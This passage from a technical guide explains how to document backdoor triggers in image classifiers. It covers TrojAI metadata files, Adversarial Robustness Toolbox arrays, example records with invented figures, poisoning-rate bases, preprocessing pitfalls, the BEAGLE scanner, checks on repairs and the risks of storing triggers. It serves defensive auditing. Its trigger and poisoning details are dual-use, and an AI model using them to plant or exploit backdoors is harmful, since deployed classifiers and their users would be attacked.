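Weight analysis gives only a score for the whole model. An auditor can use the score to choose which of several hundred downloaded models to examine first, but it provides no trigger for another person to test. To describe the trigger, the auditor would have to run trigger inversion on the suspicious models. If inversion found nothing unusual, the two results would conflict. The weight classifier may have produced a false positive, or the inversion may have been set up for the wrong kind of trigger, such as a patch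 when the attacker used a photo filter.

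## Writing the trigger record

A trigger record contains a trigger's description, class mapping and measured effect, and how the author established each. Two existing formats cover much of this. NIST publishes a set of files with its TrojAI image classifiers, and IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a Python library of attacks and defences, produces arrays and reports that the author can save.

### The TrojAI files

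The table lists the main files in the second TrojAI round, a collection of 1,104 traffic-sign classifiers. The two metadata files cover the whole collection, and each model comes with its own set of the other files.

| File | Contents |
|---|---|
| METADATA.csv | Details of every model, such as its target class and the colour of its trigger |
| METADATA_DICTIONARY.csv | An explanation of each column in METADATA.csv |
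| config.json | The settings for generating the images and training the model |
| triggers.png | The trigger's mask, for polygon triggers only |
| ground_truth.csv | One integer, which shows whether the model has a backdoor |
| example-accuracy.csv | The model's accuracy on the example images |
| model_detailed_stats.csv, model_stats.json | Training statistics for each pass through the data and for the final model |
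| model.pt | The trained model |

The integer in ground_truth.csv is enough to score a detector, but reproducing a trigger takes several files. For a polygon trigger, triggers.png gives the shape and METADATA.csv gives the colour.

#### Controlled and uncontrolled factors

NIST separates the factors it varied on purpose from those it calls "uncontrolled but recorded". In the first round, *image-classification-jun2020*, the designers controlled three factors across 1,000 models: the network design, the trigger's size (around 6% or 20% of the foreground image, meaning the sign) and the poisoning rate (around 10% or 50% of the target class). The colour and number of sides of each polygon were uncontrolled. In the second round, the designers controlled the number of classes, the type of trigger and the number of classes it attacked, and left trigger size and poisoning rate uncontrolled.

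Whether a factor was controlled affects what a reader can conclude from the records. Designers choose the levels of a controlled factor so that they can compare them fairly. But an uncontrolled factor may vary along with something else, for instance if the red triggers happen to be larger than the blue ones. Uncontrolled factors are still worth recording because, in the first round, NIST found that none of the three controlled factors was strongly related to how hard a backdoor was to detect, so an explanation may lie in one of the others.

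Zoom and rotation vary between the images used to train one model, so METADATA.csv has no single value for them. An author can record the range instead, such as rotation of up to 30 degrees either way.

The first-round description also uses "Trigger strength" for both the trigger's size and the poisoning rate. A record needs a separate name for each.

#### A list of individual images

The TrojAI project also has software for creating backdoored models. According to TrojAI's *Getting Started*, each experiment lists its training images, clean test images and triggered test images in separate tables. Each table has the same four columns: the file, its true label, its training label and whether it has the trigger. These columns distinguish several kinds of training image, as the digit example shows.

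| True label | Training label | Trigger | Kind of image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | Clean |
| 1 | 5 | Yes | Poisoned, with a changed label |
| 5 | 5 | Yes | Poisoned, with an unchanged label |
| 7 | 7 | Yes | Cover image |
| 1 | 5 | No | Labelling mistake |

A stamped 5 labelled "5" and a stamped 7 labelled "7" look alike in this list, so the reader also needs to know that 5 is the target class.

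The software saves a clean image and its modified version under the same file name in different folders. A reader can subtract one from the other to see which pixels changed.

### The Toolbox's functions, arrays and reports

The backdoor attack in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.attacks.poisoning* module takes a function that stamps a trigger on an image. The attack returns the stamped images with their new labels. The library provides add_single_bd for a single pixel and add_pattern_bd for a small pattern.

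Both functions measure the trigger's position from the bottom and right edges, with a default distance of 2. In a 28 by 28 image, this puts the single pixel at row 26, column 26, counting from 0, one step in from the corner. The pattern adds three more pixels, at (25, 25), (26, 24) and (24, 26). The module's documentation page doesn't list either function, so a reader who sees only "add_single_bd, default settings" would have to find the position in the source code.

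The default brightness is 1, which is white if pixel values run from 0 to 1 but almost black if they run from 0 to 255. The library's example code for handwritten digits avoids this problem by using the brightest value in the dataset.

The example code describes the attack with three arrays. One lists the source digits, another gives the target for each, and a third, is_poison, marks the images that carry the trigger. All ten digits, including 1 itself, have 1 as their target, so some of the images marked as poisoned keep their correct label.

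An array like is_poison is only useful while its entries are in the same order as the images. The example code shuffles the training images and their labels but not is_poison, so the array then marks the wrong images. The example never uses the array again, so this does no harm there, but anyone who saved it in a record would mislead the reader. The TrojAI tables avoid this by keeping the flag in the same row as the file name.

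The detectors in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.defences.detector.poison* module use the opposite convention from is_poison, with 1 for clean and 0 for poisoned. The function that scores a detector also expects this convention, so passing it is_poison would count every correct answer as a mistake.

Scoring a detector requires the true status of each image. The example code in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.4.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) supplies the detector's own answers instead. Comparing those answers with themselves would show no mistakes, however badly the detector had performed.

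#### The clustering report

The Toolbox's version of activation clustering returns an array of clean and poisoned images, together with a report whose contents depend on how the user chose to judge the clusters. The user can also have the detector recheck suspicious clusters. If a cluster still looks suspicious, the detector adds the likely source class to the report and relabels the images.

A trigger record that includes that source class should mark it as inferred and give the detector's settings. The 2018 version of the detector treated the smaller cluster as poisoned by default. It also used principal component analysis to reduce the dimensions of the activations, although Nicolae and colleagues report that independent component analysis worked better.

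Clustering doesn't find the trigger's position or measure its effect. Nicolae and colleagues show a cluster of 4s labelled "5", each with a small dot at the bottom right. Someone looking at that cluster can see the two classes but needs the stored files to find the dot's coordinates.

### The fields of a record

Each entry in a record needs a status. An entry is "known" if the author chose the value or read it from a file, "measured" if the value comes from a test on a model, and "inferred" if the author concluded it from other evidence. When none of these applies, the author should write "unknown", because a blank could also mean that they forgot the entry.

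The table shows the usual status of each entry for three kinds of author.

| Part of the record | Entries | Test-set builder | Auditor of training data | Auditor of a finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Pixel positions and values, colour channels, image size, replacement or addition | Known | Known, once they find poisoned files | Inferred |
| Marked classes | True classes and labels of the poisoned images | Known | Known for the files they find | Unknown |
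| Affected classes | Source-by-target table | Measured | Measured, after training a model | Measured |
| Poisoning | Numbers of clean and poisoned images in each class, whether the attacker added or replaced images | Known | Inferred, since they may miss some | Unknown |
| Measured effect | Attack success rate, clean accuracy, control tests | Measured | Measured, after training a model | Measured |
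| Model | File, hash, network design, software version | Known | Known for the model they train | Known |
| Preprocessing | Cropping, resizing, channel order, pixel scale, and when to add the trigger | Known | Known for the model they train | Known or inferred |
| Evidence | Scripts, random seeds, stamped images, full results, date and tester | Known | Known | Known |

A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. If somebody retrains the model and saves it under the same name, the hash changes, so a reader can tell that the record describes a different version.

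The record should also state which mask and opacity conventions it uses.

### A completed record

Here is a full record for the backdoor that makes the digit classifier label a 1 as a 5, as the person who built it might write it. All the numbers are invented.

| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Model | digits-a.pt, two convolutional and two fully connected layers, hash and software versions in model.txt | Known |
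| Input | 28 by 28 pixels, one grey channel, from 0 (black) to 1 (white) | Known |
| Preprocessing | Divide file values by 255, with no cropping or resizing | Known |
| Trigger | Replace the value at row 27, column 27 with 1, counting from 0, after preprocessing | Known |
| Marked images | Copies of 1s, relabelled as 5, with the originals kept | Known |
| Training images | 60,000 clean, including 6,000 1s and 6,000 5s, plus 600 poisoned | Known |
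| Poisoning rate | 600 of 60,600 images in the final set, or 0.99% | Known |
| Clean accuracy | 9,950 of 10,000, or 99.5% | Measured |
| Attack success rate | 990 of 1,000 stamped 1s labelled 5, or 99% (95% interval 98.2 to 99.5%) | Measured |
| Same 1s without the trigger | 1 of 1,000 labelled 5 | Measured |
| Honest model, stamped 1s | 1 of 1,000 labelled 5 | Measured |
| Another dark pixel set to white | 2 of 1,000 1s labelled 5 | Measured |
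| Effect on other digits | Largest rise in the answer 5 is 0.3 percentage points, for 7s | Measured |
| Class mapping | 1 to 5 | Known and measured |
| Stored files | Poisoning script, random seed, list of the 600 images, ten pairs of clean and stamped images, full source-by-target table | Known |
| Tester and date | Name, with the date of the last test | Known |

The stored image pairs guard against ambiguity in the written description. Linux Magazine's *Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* describes a digit trigger as a white pixel at position (3, 3), added to 600 of the 60,000 training images, whose labels were changed to 8. This description is fairly precise, but the pixel could be in the third or fourth row, depending on whether counting starts from 1 or 0. The accompanying code or a single stamped image would show which row is meant.

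### The same backdoor described from the model alone

Many people writing a trigger record can't fill it in this completely. Reese and colleagues explain that the TrojAI programme focused on finished models because organisations often get models from outside suppliers and may see little or none of the training data.

Suppose an auditor has the digit model and 100 clean images of each digit. For every pair of source and target digits, the auditor searches for a small change that makes the model classify the source digit as the target, and finds an unusually small one for classifying 1s as 5s. The record might look like this, again with invented figures.

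| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Model | digits-a.pt, with the same hash | Known |
| Input | 28 by 28 pixels, one grey channel | Known |
| Preprocessing | Values from 0 to 1, because accuracy is 99.4% on this scale and 34% with values from 0 to 255 | Inferred |
| Reconstructed trigger | Add 0.71 at row 27, column 27 and 0.22 at row 26, column 27, counting from 0 | Known |
| Planted trigger | Probably a bright mark in or near the bottom-right corner | Inferred |
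| Replacement or addition | Both give the same result on a dark corner | Unknown |
| Marked images | No training data available | Unknown |
| Training images | No training data available | Unknown |
| Poisoning rate | No training data available | Unknown |
| Clean accuracy | 994 of 1,000, or 99.4% | Measured |
| Attack success rate, reconstructed trigger | 97 of 100 stamped 1s labelled 5, or 97% (95% interval 91.5 to 99.0%) | Measured |
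| Attack success rate, planted trigger | Exact trigger not available | Unknown |
| Same 1s without the trigger | 0 of 100 labelled 5 | Measured |
| Honest model, stamped 1s | 0 of 100 labelled 5 | Measured |
| Effect on other digits | 0 of 100 labelled 5 for each of the other eight digits (upper limit of each interval 3.7%) | Measured |
| Class mapping | 1 to 5 for the reconstructed trigger | Measured |
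| Whether someone planted it | The tests can't show this | Unknown |
| Stored files | Search settings, random seed, reconstructed array, stamped images, full results | Known |
| Tester and date | Name, with the date of the last test | Known |

The reconstructed trigger gets two entries because the auditor knows its values exactly but can only guess how closely it matches the planted one. Combining the entries would make every later copy of the record list a single-pixel trigger as a two-pixel trigger.

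The auditor could improve the record by also testing whether a single pixel activates the backdoor. If the classifier labels 99 of the 100 stamped 1s as 5s when only the pixel at row 27, column 27 is set to 1, that pixel is enough, although the attacker may have used more than one.

### Poisoning rates with different bases

A poisoning rate can change fivefold or more depending on which group of images it is measured against. Suppose an attacker adds 6,000 stamped copies to 60,000 clean images. The copies come from one class of 6,000 images, and the attacker labels them all as another class that also had 6,000 images.

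| Base | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original training set | 6,000 of 60,000 | 10% |
| Final training set | 6,000 of 66,000 | 9.1% |
| Final target class | 6,000 of 12,000 | 50% |
| Original source class | 6,000 of 6,000 | 100% |

NIST gives its rates as shares of the target class. To convert such a rate, q, to a share of the final training set, suppose there were K equally large classes and the attacker added all the poisoned images to one of them. The share of the final set is then

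q / [K(1 − q) + q]

The second TrojAI round used between 5 and 25 classes. A rate of 50% is 16.7% of the final set with 5 classes and 3.8% with 25.

The base can change even within one piece of software. In Armory, a program for testing attacks and defences, the setting "fraction_poisoned" usually means a share of the source class. But according to Armory's *Poisoning* (2022), it means a share of the whole dataset for the Witches' Brew attack. In that attack, "trigger" also has a different meaning: an individual test image, with no mark added, that the attacker wants the model to misclassify.

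The Toolbox's digit example has a different problem. Its poisoning rate is set to 33%, and the code calculates how many stamped images would make up 33% of the target class. But it adds that many for each of the ten source digits, which all have the same target. In the test set, this adds 559 images per digit, or 5,590 in total, to a class with 1,135 genuine 1s. The stamped images then make up 83% of that class and 36% of the enlarged test set. An author who copied "33%" from the settings would be wrong whether they reported it as a share of the class or of the whole test set.

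Recording the number of clean and poisoned images in each class avoids all of this, because a reader can calculate whichever rate they need.

### Preprocessing errors

Software doesn't always store the channels of a colour image in the same order. Models in the first TrojAI round take input in blue, green, red order, although NIST stores their example images as red, green, blue. Models in the second round take input in red, green, blue order.

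If a tester uses the wrong channel order, a trigger with values (0.9, 0.2, 0.1) changes from red to blue. A white or grey trigger has three equal values and stays the same, so testing one would not reveal the mistake. The wrong order also changes the colours of the signs. Both rounds contain models with more than 99% accuracy, so a much lower score on the example images is a sign of a preprocessing error. A high score is weaker evidence that the order is correct, because the model may recognise the signs mainly by their shape.

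The record should also state whether the trigger is added before or after pixel scaling, because the order can change the trigger's effect. NIST asks users to apply "min-max" scaling to the range 0 to 1. If this means stretching each image so that its darkest value becomes 0 and its brightest becomes 1, adding one white pixel before scaling can darken the rest of the image. In an image with values from 51 to 204, a grey of 128 becomes (128 − 51)/(204 − 51) = 0.50. With an added pixel of 255, it becomes (128 − 51)/(255 − 51) = 0.38.

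#### Cropping and flipping

Coordinates need the same care because the two rounds prepare images differently. The second round's centre crop lowers every row and column number by 16, but the first round's example images are already 224 by 224 and need no crop. Applying the second round's instructions to them would put the trigger in the wrong place.

If the software randomly crops and flips training images after adding the trigger, one pair of file coordinates corresponds to many positions in the model's input. A 224-pixel crop can start at any of the first 33 rows of a 256-pixel image, so a trigger pixel at row 20 could end up anywhere from row 0 to row 20, or outside the crop. Left-right flipping moves a pixel from column c to column 223 − c. If the software adds the trigger after cropping and flipping, the trigger's position stays fixed.

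### Checking the record

Even a complete and consistent record can describe a backdoor that doesn't exist. In the first TrojAI round, a bug in the code that embeds triggers left six models marked as poisoned without any trigger embedded.

| Set | Models wrongly marked as poisoned |
|---|---|
| Training | id-00000184, id-00000599, id-00000858, id-00001088 |
| Test | id-00000077, id-00000083 |

The public catalogue entry, NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2021), repeats the warning about the four training models and includes an instruction not to use them. The warning doesn't mention corrected files, so someone who reads only ground_truth.csv might still count those four models as poisoned. A detector that classified all 100 test models correctly would have scored only 98 against the faulty labels.

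The training and test sets use the same style of model number. A record should name the set as well as the number, since "id-00000077" alone could refer to a model in either set.

Comparing the files with each other might not have exposed the bug. The settings describe what the designers wanted the software to do, and so does the ground-truth value if it comes from those settings. Armory automates this kind of comparison for Witches' Brew by checking a saved poisoned dataset against the current settings and reporting any differences in source, target or the size of the change. This check can catch the wrong file, but not a mistake that affects both the file and the settings.

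Stamping the recorded trigger on a few images would have exposed the missing backdoors. If a trigger works on half of all source-class images, the chance that it fails on ten independent images is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. For a trigger that works 99% of the time, ten failures in a row are practically impossible. A record therefore needs a test in which someone re-runs the trigger on the stored model, ideally someone who didn't write the record:

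1. Check that the model file has the recorded hash.
2. Run unmarked images and compare the accuracy with the recorded figure. A large difference suggests a preprocessing error.
3. Stamp the trigger by following the written description, then compare the result with a stored stamped image, pixel by pixel.
4. Run stamped images from every class and compare the answers with the recorded source-by-target table.
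5. Run the same stamped images through an honest model.

If the hash, accuracy and stamped images all match the record but the model's answers don't change, the model probably doesn't have the backdoor described there. It could still have a different one.

Re-running the trigger can't confirm the poisoning rate, because models trained with different numbers of poisoned images may behave alike. The tester has to count the training files instead. Re-running also can't confirm that a model recorded as clean has no backdoor, because the record contains no trigger to stamp.

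## What later reviewers use the record for

Once someone has checked a trigger record, people who never saw the original attack can use it to build detectors for similar backdoors, find out which backdoors a detector misses, test models derived from the backdoored one, and check repairs.

### Building scanners from past attacks

After a break-in, computer security investigators study a few examples of the attack and look for the same weakness in other systems. *BEAGLE* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to backdoors. The program needs about ten triggered images from each attacked model, along with the model itself, about 100 clean images, the source and target classes, and a GAN (a network trained to produce realistic images).

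#### Separating the trigger from the image

For triggers that cover or blend into an image, BEAGLE uses the same formula as Neural Cleanse, x' = (1 − m)x + m·t. Rearranging it gives the clean image:

x = (x' − m·t)/(1 − m)

The investigator has only the triggered image x', so the program has to estimate the clean image, the mask and the pattern together. It starts with a poor guess at the trigger and repeats six steps:

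1. Remove the estimated trigger from the attack image.
2. Use the GAN to turn the noisy result into a realistic image.
3. Remove that image from the attack image to get a better estimate of the trigger.
4. Stamp the new trigger on the reconstructed image and compare the result with the attack image.
5. Stamp the trigger on other clean images and check that the model gives the target class.
6. Check that the model assigns the reconstructed image to the source class when it has no trigger.

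Throughout, the program tries to minimise

L(f(S(c)), target) + L(f(S(v)), target) + L(f(c), source) + 100R

where c is the reconstructed clean image, v is another clean image, S stamps the estimated trigger, and L is the classification loss. The first two terms fall as the trigger becomes more effective, and the third falls as the model recognises c as the source class. R adds two differences, one between the attack image and the restamped c, and one between the image before and after the GAN changes it.

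If the trigger completely replaces a pixel, m is 1 and the formula for x becomes 0/0. Nothing of the original pixel remains, so the GAN has to supply a plausible value. This hardly matters for one pixel, whose value can be estimated from its neighbours, but if a large sticker hides part of an object, the GAN's reconstruction of that part may be guesswork.

Filters and warps need a different formula. BEAGLE calculates each new pixel value as a weighted sum of the old pixel and its eight neighbours, plus a constant. Every pixel in every colour channel has its own nine weights and constant, so describing such a trigger for a 32 by 32 colour image takes 30,720 numbers. BEAGLE tries both formulas and keeps the one that works better.

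Cheng and colleagues compared BEAGLE with Februus, an older method that cuts out the trigger area and fills the gap. The attacked models correctly classified all of BEAGLE's reconstructed clean images but only 38% of those from Februus. BEAGLE's recovered triggers had a success rate of 96%, compared with 45% for Februus. Part of the difference arises because Februus handles only patches, while many of the test triggers changed the whole image.

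#### Grouping triggers and building a scanner

The program then groups the recovered triggers. It describes a solid patch by its centre, size and pattern, and a filter or warp by its weights. In one test, Cheng and colleagues gave it 35 models with seven kinds of backdoor, and it returned 11 groups. Five kinds formed one group each, and the other two split into three groups each because those attacks used three different trigger pictures.

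For each group, BEAGLE calculates the mean and standard deviation of every feature. It then runs trigger inversion on new models, penalizing triggers outside the usual range. In 20 TrojAI models with polygon triggers, for example, the mean size was 1,317 pixels and the standard deviation was 284. The scanner adds no penalty for a mask of 1,033 to 1,600 pixels, and a penalty of 100 × |s − 1,317| for any other size s.

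The table shows how accurately three methods separated 20 backdoored models from 20 clean ones for each trigger type. For the middle column, Cheng and colleagues stamped the triggers recovered from earlier models directly on images for the new models.

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | Earlier triggers, stamped directly | BEAGLE scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polygon, all other classes as sources | 88% | 60% | 98% |
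| Polygon, one source class | 53% | 55% | 90% |
| Nashville filter | 55% | 83% | 93% |
| Toaster filter | 45% | 80% | 88% |
| WaNet, a slight warping of the image | 65% | 58% | 95% |

The old polygons were little better than guessing, which would score 50%, because the polygon in each model had a different shape, colour and position. The filters worked better because a Nashville filter is much the same in every model. A recorded single-pixel trigger would probably behave like a polygon, so stamping it on another model's input images should work only if the attacker reused roughly the same pixel and value.

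BEAGLE's advantage was smaller when researchers had already adjusted a detector by hand. On one-source polygon triggers in the second TrojAI round, BEAGLE raised the accuracy of a version of ABS tuned with the round's published details from 90.5% to 91.4%. It improved Neural Cleanse more, from 85.7% to 94.3% on polygon triggers that affected every class. False alarms fell from 85 to 21, but missed backdoors rose from 7 to 16, because the penalty also steers the search away from unusual triggers.

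### Finding out what a detector misses

A detector's average score can hide a weakness against small triggers or low poisoning rates. If the test models come with trigger records, a reviewer can split the results by each recorded factor.

NIST tested whether network design, trigger size or poisoning rate predicted how hard a backdoor was to detect in the first TrojAI round. Each detector gave every model a probability of containing a backdoor, and its loss for that model was −ln(p), where p was the probability it gave to the correct answer. A detector that always answered 50% would have a loss of 0.69. NIST plotted the losses against each factor, found the points scattered fairly evenly, and concluded that none of the three predicted how hard a backdoor was to detect.

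The scatterplots cover only two trigger sizes and two poisoning rates, so they can't show whether a single-pixel trigger or a much lower poisoning rate would have made detection harder.

#### Results from later rounds

Reese and colleagues analysed later rounds with decision trees, which make predictions through a series of yes-or-no questions. For each detector, they trained a tree to predict, from the recorded factors, which models the detector would classify correctly. They then calculated Shapley values, which estimate how much each factor contributes to the prediction.

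The table compares their findings for two rounds of image classifiers.

| Factor | February 2021, 288 models | September 2022, 216 models |
|---|---|---|
| Network design | Shifted detection accuracy by 0.5 points on average | Small effect on average, but large for some teams |
| Accuracy of the classifier | Less accurate classifiers were harder | More accurate classifiers were harder |
| Number of classes | Two teams had opposite results | Detectors were 76% accurate below 15 classes and 87% above |
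| Fog and rain in the images | Too unevenly distributed for a firm conclusion | More fog or rain made detection slightly harder |
| Filter triggers | No effect reported | Accuracy on backdoored models fell by over 20 points when there were no filters |

An average over teams can also mislead. In the 2022 round, one team's detectors were 95% accurate on ResNet-50 models but 67% accurate on MobileNet v2 models.

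Reese and colleagues suggest that the rounds differ because the detectors and datasets changed. They give more weight to the 2022 results because that year's models covered the factors more evenly. NIST controlled the chances of fog and rain in 2022, after only recording them in 2021.

In the 2021 round, unlike in NIST's first round, the poisoning rate affected detection accuracy, shifting it by 8.4 points on average. The report is inconsistent about the direction. According to the results section, backdoors were harder to detect when more of the images carried the trigger, but according to the conclusion, they were harder to detect when fewer did.

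The August 2022 round, which tested object detectors, has a similar conflict about trigger size. Detection was 89% accurate when the maximum trigger size was below 6% of the object and 78% accurate when it was larger, but according to the written conclusion, bigger triggers are easier to identify. A reviewer with the original records and detector scores could settle both questions by repeating the calculation.

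Reese and colleagues had only about 300 models for their decision trees, though the factors in the 2021 round allowed about 900 million combinations. They report that the trees reproduced the detectors' results with an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, of 95%. However, they appear to have scored the trees on data that included the trees' training examples, and they set no limit on the trees' size. A large tree can memorise its training examples, so the high score is weak evidence that the chosen factors explain the detectors' mistakes.

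#### Detectors that fit their test set too closely

A detector can also do well because it has learned features specific to one collection of models. Reese and colleagues checked for this by running detectors from the second, third and fourth rounds on models from all three rounds. One team's third-round detectors did well on third-round models but poorly on the other two sets. Another team improved over time, and some of its fourth-round detectors also did well on second-round models and reasonably well on third-round ones.

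They also compared results on the public training models with results on two hidden sets. Three early submissions from one team did very well on the training models but poorly on the hidden sets. The team's next submission did worse on the training models but better on both hidden sets, which suggests that it relied less on memorised details.

A reviewer can use trigger records to test a detector on trigger types, sizes and positions that its designers didn't use. The software version matters too. Reese and colleagues wanted to run older detectors on the September 2022 models, but the detectors couldn't load them because PyTorch, the library used to build the models, had changed.

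### Following a backdoor into retrained models

Many developers download a trained model and retrain part of it for a new task. If the original has a backdoor, the owners of the retrained models can use its trigger record to test for that specific trigger.

In the Swedish traffic-sign experiment by Gu and colleagues, the yellow square from the US attack lowered the retrained model's accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%, a drop of 13.3 percentage points. The drop was only 2.5 points when the parent model had no backdoor, so the backdoor accounts for roughly 10.8 of the 13.3 points.

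The owner of the Swedish model would have had little reason to test a yellow square without the US model's record. That record couldn't include the Swedish model's new class mapping, so a tester would still have to measure it, using a model retrained from a clean parent model as a control.

The paper's abstract gives the average drop as 25%, which matches neither the drop of 13.3 points nor the relative drop of 18%. Recording both accuracies and the difference avoids this problem.

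A parent model's hash won't identify models derived from it, so each derived model's record should include the parent's hash and list the layers that the developer retrained. The hash also helps reviewers check whether someone tampered with the model during download. Gu and colleagues found weaknesses in two public model collections, the Caffe Model Zoo and the Keras library, that could let an attacker replace a clean model with a backdoored one in this way.

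A negative result applies only to the descendant tested, because another developer might retrain fewer layers and leave more of the backdoor in place. If a descendant takes images of a different size, the tester should also try nearby positions and several brightness levels, because resizing can move or weaken a single-pixel trigger.

### Checking a repair

After someone tries to remove a backdoor, the tester can stamp the recorded trigger on the same test images and compare the results with those from before the repair. The TrojAI programme combined the loss of attack success and the loss of clean accuracy in one score, which it called fidelity:

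fidelity = [(A₀ − A₁)/A₀] × (C₁/C₀)

A₀ and A₁ are the attack success rates before and after the repair, and C₀ and C₁ are the clean accuracies. If a repair cuts the digit backdoor's success rate from 99% to 2% and clean accuracy from 99.5% to 98.5%, the score is (97/99) × (98.5/99.5), or about 0.97. For a model that never had a backdoor, the first factor is set to 1, so the score falls only if the repair lowers clean accuracy.

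The repair has failed if the recorded trigger still works. Even if it doesn't, the backdoor may still respond to something else. A repair might train the digit classifier to ignore a white pixel at row 27, column 27 while leaving it sensitive to a grey pixel there or a white one next to it. The attacker may also have planted a second trigger that nobody recorded.

Cheng and colleagues repaired models by stamping BEAGLE's recovered triggers on clean images, keeping the correct labels and retraining the models on these images. Across ten kinds of attack on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 99.3% to 4.8%, compared with 12.5% after the NAD repair method. Clean accuracy fell from 91.4% to 88.1%. These are good results, but the attack success rates were measured with known triggers.

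Abad and colleagues did a similar repair with the exact planted trigger. For most attacks, that trigger's success rate fell close to chance, but many of the alternative triggers they had found beforehand still worked, and a new search found more. They also retrained on the alternative triggers, but on CIFAR-10 the success rate of those triggers stayed above 95% for three of the four attacks. Some of these image changes may again be ordinary adversarial examples, but the experiment shows that a model can pass the recorded-trigger test and still be easy to push towards the target class.

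A tester can make the check harder to pass by moving the pixel, changing its brightness, stamping it on images from every class and repeating trigger inversion on the repaired model. Using a repair method that doesn't need the trigger also keeps the recorded trigger as an independent test. One such method from the TrojAI programme, SEAM, first retrains the model on randomly labelled clean images until it loses both the backdoor and its ability to do its normal task. It then restores that ability with a small set of correctly labelled images.

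Even this wouldn't prove that the backdoor is gone. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, because some weakness may remain after any of the repairs they studied.

### Legal duties and standards

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. Article 15 requires measures, where appropriate, to protect these systems against attacks such as poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained models and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Neither article mentions triggers or specifies which of their features to record.

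Article 12 doesn't impose a general duty to store every input image. A reviewer could learn from a log of times and predicted classes that the digit classifier predicted 5, but couldn't find the bright corner pixel without the image.

These duties don't apply yet. Under the amended dates, they start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and law enforcement, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

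NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning discusses triggers and ways to reconstruct them, but it is voluntary guidance and doesn't define a trigger record. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists inserting a backdoor trigger as a technique and recommends logging a model's inputs and outputs. An operator who followed that advice might capture an image containing the trigger, but would still have to work out the trigger's position, value and class mapping.

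The detailed public records come from benchmarks and research tools. NIST's metadata describe backdoors that its team planted, and Cheng and colleagues tested BEAGLE on models that researchers had backdoored for experiments. BEAGLE relies on users to notice strange mistakes, save the images and send them to an analyst. Reese and colleagues advise organisations to check where models come from and monitor their behaviour. Neither source provides evidence that operators of deployed classifiers keep trigger records.

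### Risks of keeping trigger records

A stored trigger can help an attacker as well as a defender. Anyone who reads the digit record learns how to make every unrepaired copy of that model label a 1 as a 5. The risk also applies to descendants that still respond to the trigger. It seems smaller for unrelated models, since stamping old polygons on new models worked poorly.

The record's owner can restrict access to the trigger while sharing the model's hash and a warning more widely, so that people with copies of the model know to ask for the test. Keeping a single-pixel trigger secret does little to protect it, though, because someone with access to the digit classifier could try a white pixel at all 784 positions on 100 images of 1s with only 78,400 predictions. A larger pattern is harder to guess, because a 5 by 5 square of black and white pixels has about 33.5 million versions, even if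 its position is known. An attacker who has the weights may still find a similar pattern through trigger inversion.

Stored images create a separate risk, because a photograph from a face-recognition system may be personal data. BEAGLE separates the trigger from the image, but if it works well, the clean image it reconstructs still looks like the person. For a fixed pixel or pattern, the record's owner can instead store the trigger's values and demonstrate them on synthetic or public images. NIST's traffic-sign collection, for example, uses invented signs. However, if the original attack images are deleted, a later investigator can't check whether the first investigator extracted the trigger correctly.

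Old records can also give false confidence about new attacks. Cheng and colleagues ran scanners built from polygon and filter triggers on 20 models with WaNet backdoors and 20 clean ones. The polygon scanner classified all 40 models as clean, so its accuracy was 50%. The filter scanner reached 53%, and a scanner built from WaNet examples reached 93%.

The polygon scanner could also have trouble finding a single-pixel trigger. Its size penalty for a one-pixel mask would be 100 × (1,317 − 1), or 131,600, so the search would strongly favour larger patterns. Reviewers can reduce this risk by also running a general search that doesn't use a recorded size range, and by building a new scanner when they find a trigger the old ones missed.
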